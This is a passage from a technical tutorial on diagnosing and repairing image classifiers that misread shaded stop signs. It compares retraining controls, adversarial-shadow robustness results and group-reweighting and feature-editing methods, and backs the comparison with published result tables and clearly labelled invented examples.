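| Stop signs under soft-edged shadows | Corrects it | Corrects it | Little effect |
| Unshaded stop signs | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

The most natural repair, adding shaded stop signs, is the least informative, because it should work under all three explanations.

The predictions should cover other images too. If the network failed because it was trained on too few shaded images, the repaired version should read more shaded stop signs correctly but about as many blurred, unshaded ones as before. If accuracy on the blurred signs improves just as much, the extra training images probably made the network more robust in general.

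A retrained network may read the case image correctly by chance, so the investigator should train, say, ten networks with the extra images and ten without, then compare how many in each group read it correctly.

### Repairs that work for another reason

Networks trained on pictures repainted in the styles of paintings rely more on shape and classify noisy and blurred pictures better. Researchers commonly assumed that the greater reliance on shape caused the improvement. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption by training networks on edge maps, which keep an object's outlines but remove its texture.

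Mummadi and colleagues tested networks on 400 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted. An ordinary network classified 63 of them by shape, a network trained on repainted pictures 144, and one trained on edge maps 155. But only training on repainted pictures considerably improved accuracy on corrupted images. They conclude that the variety of styles made the networks more robust and that the preference for shape was a by-product. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) also treats the causal link between shape preference and robustness as only a hypothesis.

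*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) reports a clearer case in models that answer questions about pictures. These models often guess the answer from the wording of the question. A repair called HINT trains them to rely on the parts of the picture that people consider relevant.

| Training | Accuracy when the mix of answers changes |
|---|---|
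| No repair | 40.1% |
| HINT with relevant regions | 48.2% |
| HINT with irrelevant regions | 48.0% |
| HINT with random regions | 48.1% |
| A penalty on every answer, right or wrong | 48.9% |

All four repairs also lowered accuracy on the training set, from 84% to between 71% and 78%. They seem to have worked by weakening the model's tendency to guess, not by directing it to the right part of the picture. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, object that the image data in such tests often lacked the relevant information, and found that these methods can be much more effective when it is present. Directing the model to the right regions may therefore help, but the original gain in accuracy was not evidence that it did.

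*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem with heatmaps. Networks trained to rely on expert-marked regions performed better on new data, but the improvement was not strongly linked to how well the heatmaps matched those regions.

The safeguard is a control that adds an equal amount of unrelated data. In the worked example, 200 unshaded stop signs raised the margin by only 0.2. A stricter control would use 200 stop signs with bright patches or coloured bands as large as the shadows. If those raised the margin to +0.9 as well, the repair would no longer be evidence that the network needed more shaded signs.

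The control should closely resemble the suspected cause. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested suspected cues by editing them and measuring how much the classifier's output changed. With generic pixel edits as the comparison, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as swapping a background for another of the same type. Using placebos as the comparison removed these false alarms.

### Retraining with random shadows

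Zhong and colleagues tried to repair their two sign classifiers by adding shadows to the training images. Searching for the most harmful shadow for every image in every pass would have taken too long, so they used shadows with random positions and darkness. They then repeated their search for harmful shadows on the retrained networks, with k at 0.43.

| | LISA, before | LISA, after | GTSRB, before | GTSRB, after |
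|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 99.63% | 99.56% | 99.00% | 98.91% |
| Images that withstood the search | 1.73% | 40.93% | 9.53% | 25.57% |
| Average tries per successful shadow | 91 | 850 | 127 | 465 |

The repair barely reduced ordinary accuracy, but the search could still find shadows that made the networks misread 59% of the American signs and 74% of the German ones. The improvement fits the idea that the networks had trained on too few shadows. However, Zhong and colleagues report no control with other distortions, so some of the improvement may come from more varied training images in general. They also give no error rate for shadows that weren't chosen to cause errors, which would be more relevant to the case image.

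*Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (Wang, Mayor and colleagues, 2022) combines random shadows with a fourth input channel next to red, green and blue. This channel contains either an edge map or a threshold map. The threshold map marks each pixel that is brighter than a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Inside a shadow, the pixel's brightness and the average fall by the same factor, so the threshold map changes mainly at the shadow's border. The table shows the share of German signs that withstood the search.

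| Coefficient k | No repair | Random shadows only | With threshold map | With edge map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (very dark) | 2.6% | 15.9% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 0.43 (average) | 9.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| 0.70 (faint) | 33.3% | 55.3% | 78.6% | 85.5% |

Wang and colleagues chose this repair partly because heatmaps suggested that sign classifiers make little use of a sign's outline and lettering. The result doesn't show that this diagnosis is correct, because their training also included rotated, shifted and sheared copies of the signs. They consider the remaining failure rate too high for critical tasks such as sign recognition.

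### Repairs for a learned cue

If the network has learned to treat shade as evidence for "speed limit", a repair should break that association. Most repairs start by sorting the training images into groups by class and cue, such as shaded stop signs and unshaded ones. Delzer and Bender compared several of these repairs.

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight to the groups on which the network does badly:

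loss = Σ w(g) · L(g)

L(g) is the average loss in group g, and the weight w(g) grows while that loss stays high. A large network can reduce the loss on a few shaded stop signs by memorising them, so the method also needs a strong penalty on large values of the network's own weights.

DFR (deep feature reweighting) keeps every layer except the last, which it refits on equal numbers of images from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect the octagon and the letters, and that the last layer gives them too little weight. Alavi tested a related repair, which refits the last layer on images edited to break the link between cue and class. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, this repair reached 95.7% accuracy in the worst group. In a different test, with a network trained from scratch, it reached only 19.0%, while retraining the whole network on edited images reached 71.3%.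 The second network had never learned to represent the real difference between the classes.

ClArC (class artifact compensation) looks for the direction v that separates activations with the cue from those without it. One version, P-ClArC, resets every image's activations h along that direction to the average for images without the cue, z:

new h = h + (v · z − v · h) · v

Suppose a layer has two units, v is (0.6, 0.8), v · z is 2, and the case image has activations of (5, 5), so v · h is 7. Subtracting 5v gives new activations of (2, 1). This returns the shadow signal to its normal level, but if the first unit also responds to letter strokes, that response has fallen from 5 to 2. The repair can therefore damage features that overlap with the shadow signal. Another version, RR-ClArC, leaves the activations alone and retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output depends on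 v.

CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) needs no group labels. A diffusion model edits each training image until the network changes its label, and a person or a second classifier judges the result. If a shadow alone changed the network's label from "stop" to "speed limit", the judge still labels the image "stop", and the program adds it to the training set. The program discards edits that changed the sign itself.

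Errors by the judge can sharply lower accuracy. One of Alavi's bird tests used pictures with edited backgrounds for the repair. When 5% of those pictures showed a bird of the other class but kept the old label, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### How the repairs compare

Delzer and Bender trained ResNet-18 networks on nine biased collections and applied each repair to the same networks. Eight collections had 1,000 images each, with 800 for training and 200 for validation, used here to choose the repair's settings. In the symmetric versions, 98% of one class had the cue and 98% of the other lacked it, so the two smallest groups each had eight training images and two validation images. The asymmetric versions had one group this small.

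The cues were the brightness behind a small square, the opacity of a watermark on pictures of smiling and unsmiling faces, gender in the blond-hair task, and a colour cast that differed between hospitals in the tissue samples. The ninth collection shows ovarian follicles, whose size correlates with their stage of growth. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, using correct group labels.

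| Collection | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
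| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD did best on six of the nine collections, but its judge was a classifier trained on unbiased images, which gave it information the other methods lacked. Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD. CFKD achieved nothing on the asymmetric tissue collection, and the researchers could not find out why.

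DFR was at a disadvantage because, for most collections, it refitted the last layer on only 32 images, which the network had usually memorised. Its developers recommend using fresh images. In Alavi's comparison on larger collections, DFR raised accuracy in the worst group from 74.1% to 92.2% on a standard set of bird pictures, and Group DRO raised it to 86.3%. The ranking of the methods therefore depends heavily on how many labelled images are available.

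### Missing labels and scarce validation images

Every method in the table except CFKD needs to know which images contain the cue. For shade in GTSRB, someone would have to label the pictures. SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which Lapuschkin and colleagues used to group heatmaps, can reduce this work. It calculates the similarity between the heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ of two images:

similarity(i, j) = exp( −‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / (2σ²) )

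The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The program links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, uses the links to arrange all the heatmaps in a space with few dimensions, and looks for clusters. A person then works out what the images in each cluster have in common.

SpRAy labelled the squares almost perfectly, but it gave Delzer and Bender no usable labels for four of the nine collections. In one small group of unsmiling faces, only 20% of the labels were right. Automatic clustering rarely worked, so the researchers mostly outlined the clusters by hand. Some clusters followed accidental patterns, such as a black bar across a few tissue pictures. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on the follicles, below the unrepaired network's score.

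Even with correct labels, two validation images can't reliably show which settings are best. Suppose a poor setting has a 20% chance of getting each image right, and so a 4% chance of getting both right. If someone tries 50 such settings, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets both right, assuming they succeed or fail independently. This problem affected P-ClArC and RR-ClArC most because they have many settings to try. CFKD instead selects settings using the share of edits that the judge accepts as real changes of class, so it depends on the judge here too.

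### Editing the weights with one pair of images

The case image and its unshadowed twin are the kind of pair needed for a newer repair. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, treat a layer's weights W as a memory that turns an input pattern k into an output W · k. They change the weights so that the pattern k* from the corrupted image produces the output that the clean image would:

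new W = W + Λ · (C⁻¹ · k*)ᵀ

C summarises the patterns the layer normally receives, which helps to preserve its other responses. The program adjusts Λ, a list of numbers, until the output matches the target.

The researchers choose which layer to edit by applying Integrated Gradients along the path from the corrupted image to the clean one. Each layer's scores add up to the same change in output, so the layers can be compared. The program edits the layer with the largest estimated effect, measures the result and repeats. It stops if overall accuracy falls too far.

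In one test, a planted pattern made a network give a chosen wrong label to 99.94% of pictures. Editing the network with one cleaned picture cut this to 1.34% and kept overall accuracy at about 93.7%. In a more realistic test, a skin lesion classifier was 26 percentage points more accurate on pictures with coloured patches than on pictures without them. Editing with ten cleaned pictures reduced this gap to 1.5 points, while ordinary retraining on 20 left it at 11.5.

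An edit based on a single picture also worked when the planted pattern was fainter, bolder or in another place, leaving fewer than 10% of pictures with the wrong label. But Yang and colleagues did not test shadows, which also vary in shape and softness. Correcting the case image this way would be weak evidence for a diagnosis, because the edit forces the image's activations to resemble those of its twin. Testing the edit on other shaded signs is the only way to find out whether it removed a general weakness.

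### Testing the repaired network

The final check needs photographs, taken in sun and in shade, of physical signs that were not used to train the network or choose the repair. Frames of the same sign are too similar to count as separate tests. Even if the network reads 100 different stop signs correctly, its true error rate could be about 3%, since a network with that rate would read all 100 correctly about 5% of the time.

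Results should be reported separately for each class and shadow depth. The invented figures below compare the network from the worked example before and after training on 200 extra shaded stop signs, with 200 test signs in each row.

| Test signs | Misread before | Misread after | Newly misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, unshaded | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stop, faint shadow | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Stop, dark shadow | 40 | 14 | 2 |
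| Speed limit, unshaded | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed limit, dark shadow | 6 | 19 | 15 |
| Yield, dark shadow | 20 | 18 | 3 |

Total errors fall from 80 to 57, but the repair has made the network worse at reading shaded speed-limit signs. If it labels most of the 15 newly misread signs "stop", it has probably learned to associate shade with "stop". Adding shadows to all classes equally, as Zhong and colleagues did, should avoid this.

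Repairing a network that relies on several cues can also introduce new errors. Alavi trained one on bird pictures in which both the background and a watermark usually matched the class. Repairing only the network's reliance on the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Repairing only its reliance on the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy in the worst group still rose both times.

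A repair can cause a new error by removing a cue that was helping to offset a harmful one. Suppose the lettering on another shaded stop sign adds 3 points to the margin, the background adds 2 and the shade subtracts 4. The margin is +1, so the network reads the sign correctly. If a repair stops it from using the background, the margin falls to −1 and the network misreads the sign.

Overall accuracy can hide such changes. On the 12,630 test images of GTSRB, a fall from 99.00% to 98.91% means about 11 more errors. That could be 11 new errors and no corrections, or 60 new errors and 49 corrections. The investigator should check every image that the old network read correctly and the new one misreads. The search for harmful shadows also has to start again on the repaired network, because the shadows that caused errors in the old one may not reveal its new weaknesses.
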